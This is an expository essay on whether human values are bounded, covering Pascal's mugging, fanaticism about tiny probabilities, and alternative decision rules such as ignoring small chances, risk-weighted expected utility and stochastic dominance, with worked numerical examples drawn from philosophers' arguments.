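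A bounded utility function limits how much a mugger's promise can be worth. If the best possible outcome has utility M, a chance p of it adds at most about p × M to expected utility, however much the mugger promises. A person keeps her wallet if p × M is less than the value of the money. An upper bound protects her from Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but she also needs a lower bound to protect her from Yudkowsky's, who makes a threat.

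How well a limit on utility protects the woman who refused to bet her life from the mugger depends on how high the limit is. Suppose her limit is a billion, on a scale where the rest of her life has a utility of 1, and she would accept a one-in-two-million risk of death for five dollars. Five dollars is then worth about one two-millionth of her remaining life. If she thinks the mugger has less than a one-in-two-quadrillion chance of being honest, no promise could persuade her to pay him five dollars. But if she puts the chance at one in a billion, she would pay for any prize with a utility above about 500.

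If she would refuse to pay five dollars for a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however good, her limit is only about 500. Refusing to risk a small sum therefore implies a much lower limit than refusing to risk a life at the same odds. It is also harder to believe that people would refuse every prize, because many spend a few dollars on lottery tickets with a one-in-hundreds-of-millions chance of the jackpot.

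People can refuse to pay a mugger for reasons other than bounded values. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay that defends bounded utility, points out that anyone could extract money from a person who pays, and suggests that people who never give in to threats will receive fewer of them. Someone with an unbounded utility function could refuse for either reason, so a refusal is better evidence of bounded values when nobody else will hear about it.

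A commenter on the essay argues that an unbounded function can be safe too, if very large prizes are improbable enough. Suppose each planet in the universe adds 1 to a person's utility, and the probability that there are exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Her utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is only 2. The essay's author replies that this works only for someone who considers large numbers less probable just because they are large, and thinks Yudkowsky's essay has already refuted such beliefs.

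### Imagining a utopia

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives another reason to think human values are bounded, based on imagining an ideal world. Early improvements make a large difference, but later ones make less and less, and the world seems to approach an optimum. This happens whether the improvements add more happy people or make one person extremely happy, and imagined dystopias seem to approach a worst case in the same way. By contrast, someone who valued only paper clips could improve any world by adding more of them and would never come near an optimum. The author doesn't know how many people's values seem to them to level off like this.

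The argument has to cover every kind of good at once. An earlier post had argued that additional people add less and less utility. A reader quoted in the essay points out that this would defeat a mugger who promises to create a vast number of happy copies of a woman called Alice, but not one who promises to create a single copy and give her a vast amount of utility. Another commenter suggests why the good in one person's life might also have a maximum. Over a fixed time, a person may reach a point where she feels pleasure at every moment, has everything she wants, or has every good thing on some list. Any further gain then has to come from a longer life or from more people.

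However, the square-root function also has diminishing returns and has no upper limit, and people may not be able to tell by introspection whether their own utility function is bounded. If each improvement adds half as much utility as the one before, starting from 1, the total never exceeds 2. If the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes every number, although it takes more than 12,000 improvements to pass 10. A person who imagined a few dozen improvements would find that each added less than the last in both cases. The author expects that an unbounded function would make every improvement feel about equally large, which is true of a function that counts paper clips but not of a logarithm, which is also unbounded. The impression that there is a best possible world is stronger evidence than the impression of diminishing returns, but it is still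 only an impression about worlds far outside anyone's experience.

The commenter who described the maximum also worries that the feeling comes from habituation. People tend to get used to good fortune and return to roughly their earlier level of happiness. When they imagine one more improvement to an already excellent world, they may be predicting how soon they would stop noticing it, and so underestimate how much better it would make the world. The commenter thinks this could hide a lack of limits "particularly in the negative direction". The essay's author doesn't share that intuition about suffering, and the commenter answers that the objection applies to happiness too.

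A different commenter asks where the limit lies. If it is low enough to affect ordinary decisions, it looks like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about a large number of people hardly more than about a small one. If it is extremely high, nobody could tell it from no limit in practice. The author in effect accepts this second point, placing the limit above any future that humanity can hope for, though not wildly above, and saying that the claim isn't meant to guide real decisions. A limit that high affects only what a person would do in extreme cases, which include the muggings and the bets on a life.

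The same commenter thinks that a person with bounded values would care less and less about each new thing as she approached the highest utility she could have. Eventually she would reach what the commenter calls "utility death", too jaded to care about anything.

If utility only represents preferences, a bound on it doesn't imply that a person's desire for more fades near the limit, because a step in utility is small only in comparison with other steps. Near the limit, the next improvement is small compared with losing everything she has, so she would risk very little to get it. But she could still prefer it to staying where she is, and work hard for it when nothing else was at stake. The objection is more serious for a realist who takes utility to be the strength of a person's desires, because on that view the person's desire for more really would fade.

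## The view that human values are unbounded

Some people say that their desire for more doesn't fade at all. Yudkowsky writes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". He was responding to the philosopher Vann McGee, who argues in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999) that a bookmaker could guarantee a loss for anyone with an unbounded utility function. Yudkowsky answers that "the utility function is not up for grabs". If his values conflict with a rule for making decisions, he would rather find a new rule than change his values.

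That answer assumes that Yudkowsky's values are unbounded. For a constructivist, a person has a utility function only if some function fits their preferences, so Yudkowsky can take only his preferences as given. He states one of them precisely enough to check which functions fit it.

### An offer of eternal life

Yudkowsky compares two gambles. The first gives him an 80.0001 per cent chance of living N years. The second gives him an 80 per cent chance of living forever and a 0.0001 per cent chance of living a googolplex (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) years. We can assume that he otherwise dies at once. He says that he would not prefer the first gamble for any finite N, and that this is enough to make his utility function unbounded.

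But a bounded function can produce the same preference. Let dying at once have utility 0, living T years have utility 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is a fixed number of years, and living forever have utility 2. The utility of a finite life increases with its length but stays below 1. The first gamble's expected utility is therefore always below 0.800001, while the second's is at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A person with this function would choose the second gamble whatever N was, even though no outcome has a utility above 2.

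This works because living forever is better than every finite life by at least some fixed amount, which can be tiny. If living forever had a utility of 1.000002 instead of 2, she would still choose the second gamble every time. If its utility were exactly 1, the limit that the utilities of finite lives approach, she would switch to the first gamble once N exceeded a googolplex by more than about 13.6τ.

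Yudkowsky's preference even counts against an unbounded function of years lived. Suppose living forever has some finite utility F. The second gamble is then worth at most 0.800001 × F. If the utility of finite lives had no limit, some life of N years would have a utility above F, and he would have to prefer the first gamble for that N. He can avoid this only by giving eternal life infinite utility, which violates the continuity axiom and is different from saying that utility is unbounded.

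A better case uses only finite lives. Suppose that, however long a life a person could have for certain, she would accept a 1 per cent risk of dying at once in exchange for some longer finite life. Each exchange then multiplies the utility by at least 100/99, so it eventually passes any number, as badness did in the earlier example of ever more deaths. Her utility function is therefore unbounded, although she never accepted more than a 1 per cent risk in any one exchange. Many people who would never stake their lives on a one-in-a-billion chance might accept every one of these exchanges. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) build a three-way dilemma from this conflict in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

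### The number of happy lives

Goodsell observes that arguments for unbounded utility usually tie utility to a quantity that has no limit. Early writers on gambling used money, but people want money only for what they can do with it. Ethics offers two better candidates, the number of happy lives and their length.

Total utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total. If every happy life contains the same amount, a total utilitarian who ranks gambles by expected total wellbeing has a utility function that is linear in the number of happy lives. That function is unbounded if there is no upper limit on how many people could exist. Total utilitarians generally also think that a hundred years of steady happiness contain twice as much wellbeing as fifty. If so, a single person could provide any amount of utility by living long enough.

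Few people accept total utilitarianism in full, but much weaker views also imply unbounded utility. Goodsell points out that utility could grow only with the square root of the number of lives and still be unbounded. The millionth life would then add only about a two-thousandth as much utility as the first.

Many rivals of total utilitarianism don't impose a bound either. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) discusses averagism, on which an outcome is as good as the average wellbeing of the people in it. Adding people at the same level of happiness doesn't raise the average, but one sufficiently long and blissful life can raise it as high as we like. Prioritarians who add up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing count the same amount for each additional equally happy person, so their total has no limit. Beckstead and Thomas add that caring about equality or human achievement as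 well as wellbeing doesn't automatically create a bound.

They are less sure that the value of extra years in a single life is unbounded. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of the view that extra years have only limited value for the person who lives them. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this view, and they doubt even more that the badness of extra years is limited, because a further year of a bad life doesn't seem any less bad when it follows many others. Wilkinson leaves the question open and uses examples with many separate people, so a reader who agrees with Williams can still follow Wilkinson's argument.

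Beckstead and Thomas also mention that theorists can derive an unbounded utility function from principles that sound far more modest than total utilitarianism. One is the Pareto principle, which implies that two gambles are equally good if they are equally good for each person. Another is anonymity, the principle that it doesn't matter which people get the benefits.

Suppose a thousand strangers will die unless a rescue coordinator acts. She can hold a lottery among them and save the winner, or she can take a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving them all. Each stranger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival either way, so by the Pareto principle the two options are equally good. By anonymity, the lottery is as good as saving one particular stranger for certain. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people is therefore as good as saving one for certain, which makes the utility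 of saving a thousand people a thousand times that of saving one. The same reasoning works for a million people or any other number. Utility then has no limit, provided that saving one person counts for as much in a large group as in a small one. An averagist would deny that assumption, since one rescue raises the average less when there are more people.

A coordinator with the saturating function would reject the Pareto principle. She assigns a utility of 0.5 to the lottery and about 0.001 to the chance of saving everyone, so she would strongly prefer the lottery even though it isn't better for any of the strangers. She could say that it matters whether anybody survives at all. This claim is easier to believe if the thousand strangers are the last people on Earth than if billions of others are safe elsewhere.

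### A chocolate bar and 990 million lives

Goodsell also presents an argument that doesn't start from any ethical theory. He credits it to McGee, whose version used lengths of life, and to the philosopher Caspar Hare, who presented it to him. If the utility of happy lives has an upper limit, then the utility of some number of happy lives, n, is already very close to it. The argument uses four possible worlds. In the first, only one person exists, and that person has a happy life. The second is the same except that this person gets an extra chocolate bar and is slightly happier. In the third, 100n people are born, but all except n of them die painlessly as babies. In the fourth, all 100n survive and have happy lives.

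Take the saturating function, 1 − 1/(n + 1), and suppose the chocolate bar adds a millionth of a happy life. Let n be 10 million, so 100n is a billion. Somebody has to choose between two gambles before a fair coin toss determines whether the world is the nearly empty one or the full one.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person with an extra bar: 0.50000025 | 10 million survive: 0.9999999 |
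| No chocolate | One happy person: 0.5 | One billion survive: 0.999999999 |

The chocolate bar adds 0.00000025 to utility if the coin lands heads. The other gamble saves 990 million lives if the coin lands tails, but this adds only 0.000000099. Since heads and tails are equally likely, a person with the saturating function chooses the chocolate. She would choose it however many lives the other gamble saved, because all the lives after the first 10 million can add no more than 0.0000001 in total.

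Goodsell calls this ridiculous and reports that McGee, Hare, Beckstead and Thomas agree. People with unbounded utility functions can avoid it. With the square-root function, for instance, the extra survivors add more than 28,000 units of utility and the bar adds about 0.0000005.

With a higher limit, the problem arises only at larger numbers. Under n divided by n plus a trillion, the function that treats lives almost equally up to many millions, the person gives up the 990 million lives only for a vast number of others. But once about 10³⁰ people would survive anyway, she still chooses the chocolate over saving any number more. Someone with such a high limit can fairly reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10³⁰ lives, but someone whose limit is low enough to affect rescues on the scale of a single planet can't say this.

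Beckstead and Thomas give a version about one person's future, decided by a coin toss. Gamble A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Gamble B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the upper limit, B's additional years add less value than its extra second of misery takes away, so A is better. They describe this as an extreme aversion to risk, and stress that the chances involved are one in two. Anyone who adopts a bounded function to avoid long shots must also accept its effects on gambles with even odds.

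### Ten million people in groups of ten

Goodsell makes a similar point by dividing people into groups. Suppose ten people are in danger, and we can either save one of them for certain or toss a coin and save all ten if it lands heads. Most people would toss the coin. Now suppose there are a million such groups. We can save one person from each group, or toss a single coin and save all ten million people if it lands heads.

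The saturating function doesn't suit this example, because someone with it would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving any number. Suppose instead that a person's utility is n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of people saved. For one group, the coin toss has an expected utility of about 0.005 and the certain rescue 0.001, so she tosses the coin. With a single toss for a million groups, the certain rescue has a utility of 0.999 and the toss only 0.5, so she saves one person from each group, even though she would toss the coin for any one group by itself. Her preference changes at 800 groups.

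She can reasonably explain that a single coin decides what happens to every group. If each group had its own coin, about half the groups would almost certainly survive, and she would happily toss all the coins. She objects only to the even chance that everybody dies. A judgement about one group can't show that this fear is a mistake, since the worst result there is ten deaths.

However, if she picks the survivors at random, each of the ten million people has a one-in-ten chance of living, while the coin would give each of them a one-in-two chance. All of them would want her to toss it, but she has to refuse. If the coordinator with the saturating function preferred a lottery to an equally good chance for everyone, she too would have to refuse what everyone in danger would choose for themselves.

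The argument from groups also counts against some unbounded functions, such as the natural logarithm of n + 1. A person with this function tosses the coin for one group but saves one from each when there are more than eight groups. Anyone who thinks the number of groups should make no difference needs something closer to the linear or square-root function. The chocolate bar example is better evidence against a bound itself, since with the logarithm, going from 10 million survivors to a billion adds about 4.6, millions of times as much as the bar.

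### Comparing benefits in different worlds

A person who chooses the chocolate can point out that she never prefers a chocolate bar to a life when both are at stake in the same world. In the full world, giving a survivor an extra bar would add far less utility than saving even one more person. In the nearly empty world, she would much rather add 990 million happy people than one bar. The bar outweighs the lives only when the bar depends on heads and the lives depend on tails, which means comparing a gain in one world with a gain in another.

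The independence axiom permits that comparison. It lets us judge what happens on heads without considering what would have happened on tails, and in expected utility theory we then add the two judgements together. Goodsell describes each possible outcome as contributing separately to the value of a gamble. Our confidence that 990 million lives matter more than a chocolate bar comes mostly from imagining a single situation where we could provide one or the other, and the person with the bounded function agrees with us about every such situation.

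This weakens the argument but doesn't remove the strange choice. She can't avoid it by giving up independence, because then she no longer ranks gambles by expected utility and has no utility function of the relevant kind, bounded or unbounded. She would also lose the main argument that her values are bounded, because inferring this from her refusal to bet her life also relies on expected utility. If she keeps independence, she has to say that an even chance of a chocolate bar is worth more than an even chance of saving 990 million people.

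She might defend this by saying that the first lives in a world matter most, since without them nothing of value would exist. That is a good reason to care more about the first happy person than about the billionth, but a poor reason to care about the first person's chocolate bar, which doesn't keep anything valuable in existence. She could give such small pleasures very little weight, but if they have any weight, the problem will return when there are enough survivors.

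### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Arguments about coin tosses do not address what people find hardest to accept about unbounded values, their implications for tiny chances. A person is reckless, or in Wilkinson's word fanatical, if she would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility is reckless exactly when her utility has no upper limit. Wilkinson argues that recklessness is correct, at least about what is morally better, and tries to do so without assuming that we should maximise expected value.

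In Wilkinson's main example, a donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and prevent one death from malaria. Another would research a way to run human minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that he intuitively favours the nets. He defines recklessness using only finite values, so that the argument doesn't depend on infinite numbers of lives.

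Wilkinson first tries to weaken the intuition that we should refuse long shots. Psychologists have found that people reason very badly about small probabilities. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Many patients considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Since people often treat 1 per cent as zero, Wilkinson thinks we should give little weight to their refusal of long shots.

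If he is right, the refusal to bet a life at odds of one in a billion is weaker evidence for bounded values than it looked. But the jurors and patients would presumably correct themselves once somebody explained the numbers, whereas a person can understand what one in a billion means and still refuse the bet. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that human intuition is also bad with very large numbers, so the same doubts apply to our reactions to 10⁸⁰ years of happiness.

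Wilkinson also considers an objection from the philosopher Bradley Monton. People often defend expected value by saying that it does best in the long run, but a person lives only once and can't repeat a one-in-a-billion gamble often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when only the gambler's own life is at stake, but replies that morally what matters is how the whole world goes, which depends on the choices of countless people. If a million people each take an independent one-in-a-million gamble, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This reply is weaker for smaller probabilities, because recklessness applies to every probability, however small, and any fixed number of people is too few to make a success likely at most of them.

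His first positive argument, which he takes from Beckstead, resembles the series of 1 per cent risks. It starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Reducing the chance by another millionth of itself, in return for vastly more lives, seems better still. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last is better than saving one life for certain. We can continue the series until the chance is as small as we like.

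The argument assumes only transitivity and the principle that some fixed, slight reduction in probability is always worth accepting for a large enough increase in the prize. Wilkinson concedes that a person could simply reject this principle, and that doing so might seem a minor sacrifice for avoiding recklessness. Someone with a bounded function does reject it, because when a prize is already close enough to her upper limit, no larger prize makes up for losing even a millionth of her chance of winning.

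Wilkinson therefore adds a dilemma for anyone who isn't reckless. Suppose that one gamble is better than another, and we multiply the value of every outcome in both by the same positive number. It seems that the first gamble should still be better. The person who tosses a coin for one group of ten but not for a million groups violates this principle. Wilkinson argues that people who reject recklessness must either violate it too or let absurdly small differences in probability determine which gamble is better. Violating it may not be so bad, since a person with the logarithmic function also violates it and is still reckless.

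Wilkinson considers his last two arguments the strongest. One updates Derek Parfit's objection that our choices today shouldn't depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. The other is that a person who rejects recklessness may rank two gambles one way while knowing that learning more would reverse her ranking, whatever she learned.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the second of these arguments and a close variant of the first by Beckstead and Thomas, and finds neither persuasive. Each depends on a general principle that is inconsistent with recklessness once we allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Restricted versions of the principles can still support recklessness, but only with stronger additional assumptions. Russell doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is correct, and he considers all the consistent positions very strange.

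## The view that value is unbounded but choice follows another rule

Russell points out that recklessness combines a claim about value, that some outcomes are extremely good, with a claim about risk, that a tiny chance of such an outcome can be worth a large sacrifice. Someone with bounded values rejects the first claim, but a person can also accept the first and reject the second. On this view, saving ten thousand people is a thousand times as good as saving ten, and further lives never stop counting. But a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people may still be worth less than saving ten for certain, which is roughly what the rescue coordinator seemed to think.

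Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives one reason to want such a view. A reckless person would end up chasing infinite prizes. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize beats a sure good, so does the same chance of an infinitely good outcome, and the same holds for every chance above zero. She may be very confident that nothing infinitely good is possible, but she can't be certain. In practice she would have to keep looking for tiny differences in how likely her acts are to bring about an infinitely good outcome.

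The axioms of expected utility theory don't rule this view out, since someone who values every life equally can satisfy them by maximising the expected value of the linear, square-root or saturating function. To conclude that she must maximise the expected number of lives saved, we need a further principle like Bernoulli's hypothesis, which *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) calls "primitive expectationalism".

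Monton disputed the long-run argument for this principle, and Tarsney reports a general consensus that the argument fails. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao offers a new argument that also appeals to a series of choices. Zhao argues that when we consider the larger series each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we always choose the option with the highest expected value.

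This is convincing for even chances, such as a separate coin toss for each group of ten people, but much less so for long shots. If the coordinator took a one-in-a-billion chance at each of a thousand rescues, she would have about a one-in-a-million chance of saving anybody, and she would have given up the certainty of saving ten thousand people. She doesn't need to be unusually averse to risk to dislike that series.

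### Averaging a bounded function of value

The simplest alternative is to apply a bounded function to the total amount of value and maximise the expectation of the result. Suppose saving n people has value n, but the coordinator ranks gambles by the expectation of n/(n + 1 billion). Saving ten people for certain then scores about one in 100 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people scores less than one in a billion, so she refuses it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million people scores about a hundred times as much as the certain rescue, so she accepts it.

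She makes exactly the same choices as a person whose values are bounded, so she also has to choose the chocolate bar over the 990 million lives when enough people would survive anyway. She differs from that person only in her beliefs about how good the outcomes are.

She also has to justify using this function rather than another, because the amount of value doesn't determine where the function should level off. Tarsney objects that the axioms allow far too many functions. A person can satisfy them and prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten people to a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand, if her function hardly rises after ten. She can also prefer a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 people to saving a thousand for certain, if her function rises steeply enough at the 1,001st life. Some decision theorists would leave criticism of these choices to ethics. Tarsney replies that some part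 of a complete theory of choice has to rule out at least the first.

### Ignoring small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes a different rule, which is that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists Nicholas Smith among others who hold this view. It goes back to Nicolas Bernoulli, who used it to explain why people turn down the St Petersburg gamble. Cramer's complaint that he could never say how small a probability must be to count as zero still applies.

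One possible answer is that our evidence is often too imprecise to distinguish a tiny chance from none. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* considers this sort of reason. It would explain why we can ignore a mugger's promise, but not why we could ignore a lottery ticket when we know exactly how many tickets there are.

The rule also needs to specify which probabilities it covers. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game in which every outcome is improbable. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a million, and a computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and ten million and pays the player that many dollars. The player wins about five million dollars on average and can lose at most one dollar. But each number has less than a one in ten million chance of being picked, so we would ignore every outcome and have nothing left to evaluate.

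We can repair this by ignoring only the extremes. We rank the outcomes from worst to best, remove the worst until their combined chance reaches one in a million, do the same with the best, and average the rest. In Pruss's game this removes about ten numbers from each end, and the average is still about five million dollars.

A harder problem arises when small risks add up. Suppose each of ten million machines has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and making a machine safe costs one dollar. An inspector who ignores risks this small and considers the machines one at a time will spend nothing. But the chance that no machine causes a disaster is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. She could have removed that risk for ten million dollars.

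She could avoid this by considering all the machines together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt this way, as a means of reducing a person's overall risk even though the risk on any one trip is tiny. But the rule's advice then depends on how we group decisions. If each machine has a different owner, no owner faces the combined risk, and all ten million can follow the rule and spend nothing. If we instead group together every decision anyone will ever make, few kinds of risk will be small enough to ignore.

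People who ignore small chances also violate the independence axiom, and someone could exploit this. Suppose the coordinator has a ticket that is valid only if two coins both land heads, in which case it has a two-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people. Before the toss, her chance of winning is one in two million, so she ignores it. She would pay a penny to swap the ticket for one that saves a single person for certain if both coins land heads. If they do, the first ticket's chance rises to two in a million, which she no longer ignores. That ticket would now save two million people on average, so she pays another penny to swap back. If the coins land any other way, both tickets are worthless and she has lost a penny. Either way, she would have done better to keep the first ticket. She can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but then she sometimes has to act against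 her preferences at the time.

Ignoring very improbable outcomes doesn't eliminate every reckless choice. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a future containing 10³⁰ happy lives, and we can either save ten people now or raise that chance by one part in a billion. No outcome here is improbable, so under this rule we would still maximise the expected number of lives and let the ten die.

If we respond by ignoring small differences in probability too, our preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a machine will draw one of a million numbered balls, and ten million people will survive whichever it draws. Someone offers the coordinator one extra survivor in every case, in exchange for a million fewer if the machine draws ball 1. She ignores a one-in-a-million difference, so she accepts. She then accepts the same offer for each of the other balls. After a million offers, she has gained a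 million survivors and lost a million in every case, so she is back where she started, even though she preferred each arrangement to the one before.

### Giving less weight to better outcomes

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, doesn't ignore any chance completely. It belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rank-dependent family, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the gamble's other outcomes. We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the gamble is worth

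u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

Here p₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, p₃ is the chance of getting x₃, and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². Suppose each life adds 1 to her utility, and she considers a coin flip between saving five people and saving fifteen. She is sure to save at least five and has a 1/2 chance of saving ten more. She gives that chance a weight of (1/2)² = 1/4, so she values the coin flip at 5 + 1/4 × 10 = 7.5 lives, less than the average of ten, even though every life adds the same utility.

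She is still reckless despite her caution. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-billion chance gets a weight of one in a billion billion, so she would let the ten people die for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than ten billion billion. The square-root function gave the same threshold, because p² × N is greater than 10 exactly when p × √N is greater than √10. In general, if a chance p has any positive weight r(p), an outcome with a utility above 10/r(p) outweighs the ten lives, and there is always such an outcome if utility has no limit.

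To avoid recklessness, she would need either a bounded utility function or a function r that equals 0 for small enough chances. If r is 0 up to one in a million, 1 from 999,999 in a million, and rises steadily in between, the second option gives the same results as the previous rule, which removes the best and worst outcomes and averages the rest. She would then be indifferent between no chance of saving a trillion people and a one-in-two-million chance of saving them without giving anything up. She could use the ignored chances to break ties, but needing to do so shows that some principles about risk are harder to give up than others.

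### Requiring only stochastic dominance

One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a two-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people dominates a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Tarsney proposes that a rational person must avoid dominated options but may otherwise have any attitude to risk.

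By itself, this rule seems too weak. Saving ten people for certain doesn't dominate the coordinator's long shot, which has a better chance of saving more than ten. The long shot doesn't dominate the certain rescue either, so she may choose whichever she likes. But she may also prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving ten people to a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand, and one of Tarsney's complaints about the axioms was that they allow this preference.

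Tarsney's solution is to include the value of everything that a person's choice doesn't affect. If she cares about the total value in the world, her choice adds to or subtracts from a total she is very unsure of. *Exceeding Expectations* illustrates this with a gamble that has equal chances of gaining two lives and losing one. Without background uncertainty, neither gambling nor doing nothing dominates, since the gamble could turn out better or worse than doing nothing.

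Let B be the unknown value of everything else. If she does nothing, the chance that the total is at least x is the chance that B is at least x. If she gambles, it is the average of the chance that B is at least x − 2 and the chance that B is at least x + 1. Gambling therefore gives her a better chance of reaching x exactly when B is more likely to lie in the two units just below x than in the one unit just above. Suppose the probability density of B never falls by more than half over three units. Then this condition holds for every x, because the lower interval is twice as wide as the upper one and the density there is at least half as high. Gambling then dominates, so even a very cautious person has to gamble.

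A bell curve doesn't meet this condition because its density falls faster and faster towards the extremes. The result needs a distribution that thins out more slowly. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) reports the same effect for economic choices. Adding a large enough independent risk can make a gamble with a higher average dominate one that it didn't dominate before.

The effect is weaker for long shots. Suppose the coordinator thinks B has an even chance of lying within a certain range one billion lives wide. If we divide that range into 100 million intervals of ten lives each, at least one interval must have a chance of one in 200 million or more of containing B. Let x be the top of that interval. Saving ten people for certain brings the total to at least x whenever B lies in the interval, so it raises the chance of reaching x by at least one in 200 million. The long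 shot raises it by at most one in a billion, no matter how many people it might save. The long shot therefore doesn't dominate, and she may save the ten.

If the range were a trillion lives wide and the probabilities fell off slowly enough on both sides, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people would dominate, and she would have to take it. But she could still refuse a small enough chance, however large the prize. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a similar middle position, that we may rationally take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but real-world uncertainty often requires us to rank options by expected value, even when the chances seem small.

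It may seem odd that the coordinator's duty to the ten people depends on how unsure she is about lives she can't affect. Tarsney defends this result. It applies only to people who care about the total value in the world. If the coordinator cares only about the people in this rescue, she has little background uncertainty, and stochastic dominance permits almost any choice.

### Is there an amount of value apart from attitudes to risk?

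Critics can object that "a thousand times as good" has a clear meaning only if it implies which risks are worth taking. Economists have disagreed about a similar question. John Harsanyi thought that his theorem, in which society's utility is a sum of individual utilities, supported utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that those utilities represent preferences among gambles and may not be proportional to anybody's wellbeing. For example, if three outcomes give a person 1, 4 and 9 units of wellbeing but her utilities for them are 1, 2 and 3, a society that adds up utilities is adding up the square roots of wellbeing, which is a prioritarian rule. In 1991 John Weymark developed the objection, arguing that Harsanyi had shown how to represent certain preferences but not that utilitarianism is true.

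People who think value is unbounded but refuse long shots need Sen's distinction between how much good there is and the numbers that represent choices. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has since defended Harsanyi by arguing that words like "wellbeing" may not refer to any precise quantity until we choose one. If so, we can choose utility as the measure. The coordinator's belief that value has no limit would then be too vague to conflict with her bounded utility function, or to add anything to it.

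She could try to measure value without using gambles. Suppose people are in danger on two islands, and she thinks saving one more person on the first is as good as saving one more on the second, however many she has already saved on each. The natural scale gives every life the same value and adds them up, so the total has no limit. But the outcomes rank in the same order on a scale where each life doubles the value, and on one where each life halves the remaining distance to a fixed maximum. We prefer to add because it is simpler, much as we do with lengths. That is a reasonable ground for choosing a scale, but no one has to accept that the totals measure how good the outcomes are.

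Russell says that it isn't always easy to separate how good things are from how to weigh risks, because doing so takes a scale of value that doesn't depend on trade-offs between risks, and only some theories provide one. He adds that we can ask whether recklessness is correct without separating the two. But we can't avoid the difficulty of separating them when we ask whether an unbounded quantity summarises what somebody values.

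Whether an unbounded function can describe a person's values depends on which rule she follows. If the coordinator averages a bounded function of value, the unbounded quantity can't be inferred from her choices. It describes her values only if her judgements about how good outcomes are already have their own scale. Stochastic dominance needs only a ranking of outcomes, but Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty also needs amounts that she can add together. In Buchak's theory, both the utility function u and the risk function r can be derived from a person's preferences, so an unbounded u could summarise her values without a separate measure of goodness. However, she would then be reckless unless r gave small chances no weight.

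The best case for calling the quantity a summary of a person's values comes from someone who averages amounts of value at ordinary odds and ignores tiny chances. Suppose that, for every number n, the coordinator is indifferent between saving n people for certain and a coin flip between saving 2n and saving nobody. If she ranks even chances by averaging, saving 2n people must always have twice the utility of saving n, so no bounded function fits her choices. If she also satisfied independence, she could replace each certain rescue with another coin flip, and after thirty flips she would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a chance of less than one in a billion of saving more than ten billion. She stops making these replacements before that point because she ignores such small chances. An unbounded function would then describe her choices at ordinary odds, but it wouldn't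 be her utility function in the strict sense, because she doesn't rank all gambles by its expectation.

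## What people's choices show

Experimenters can test whether real people choose as the coordinator does, averaging at ordinary odds and ignoring tiny chances. They can't observe whether a person's utility has a limit, because a bounded function and an unbounded one can be identical up to the largest prize tested. For example, if a bounded function fits every choice among gambles with prizes of up to €512, so does a function that matches it up to €512 and then rises without limit. Testing larger prizes only raises the amount at which the two functions start to differ.

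Asking people about a gamble with no largest prize doesn't show whether their utility functions are bounded either. A low bid for the unlimited St Petersburg gamble is compatible with an unbounded function such as Bernoulli's logarithm. If people say they would refuse a given chance of a prize however large the prize was, they are only predicting their own choices.

Experiments can still help explain why people refuse risky gambles. If people refuse because of how they treat probabilities, or because they make mistakes, their refusals are much weaker evidence of a limit on utility than if they refuse because of how they value the prizes.

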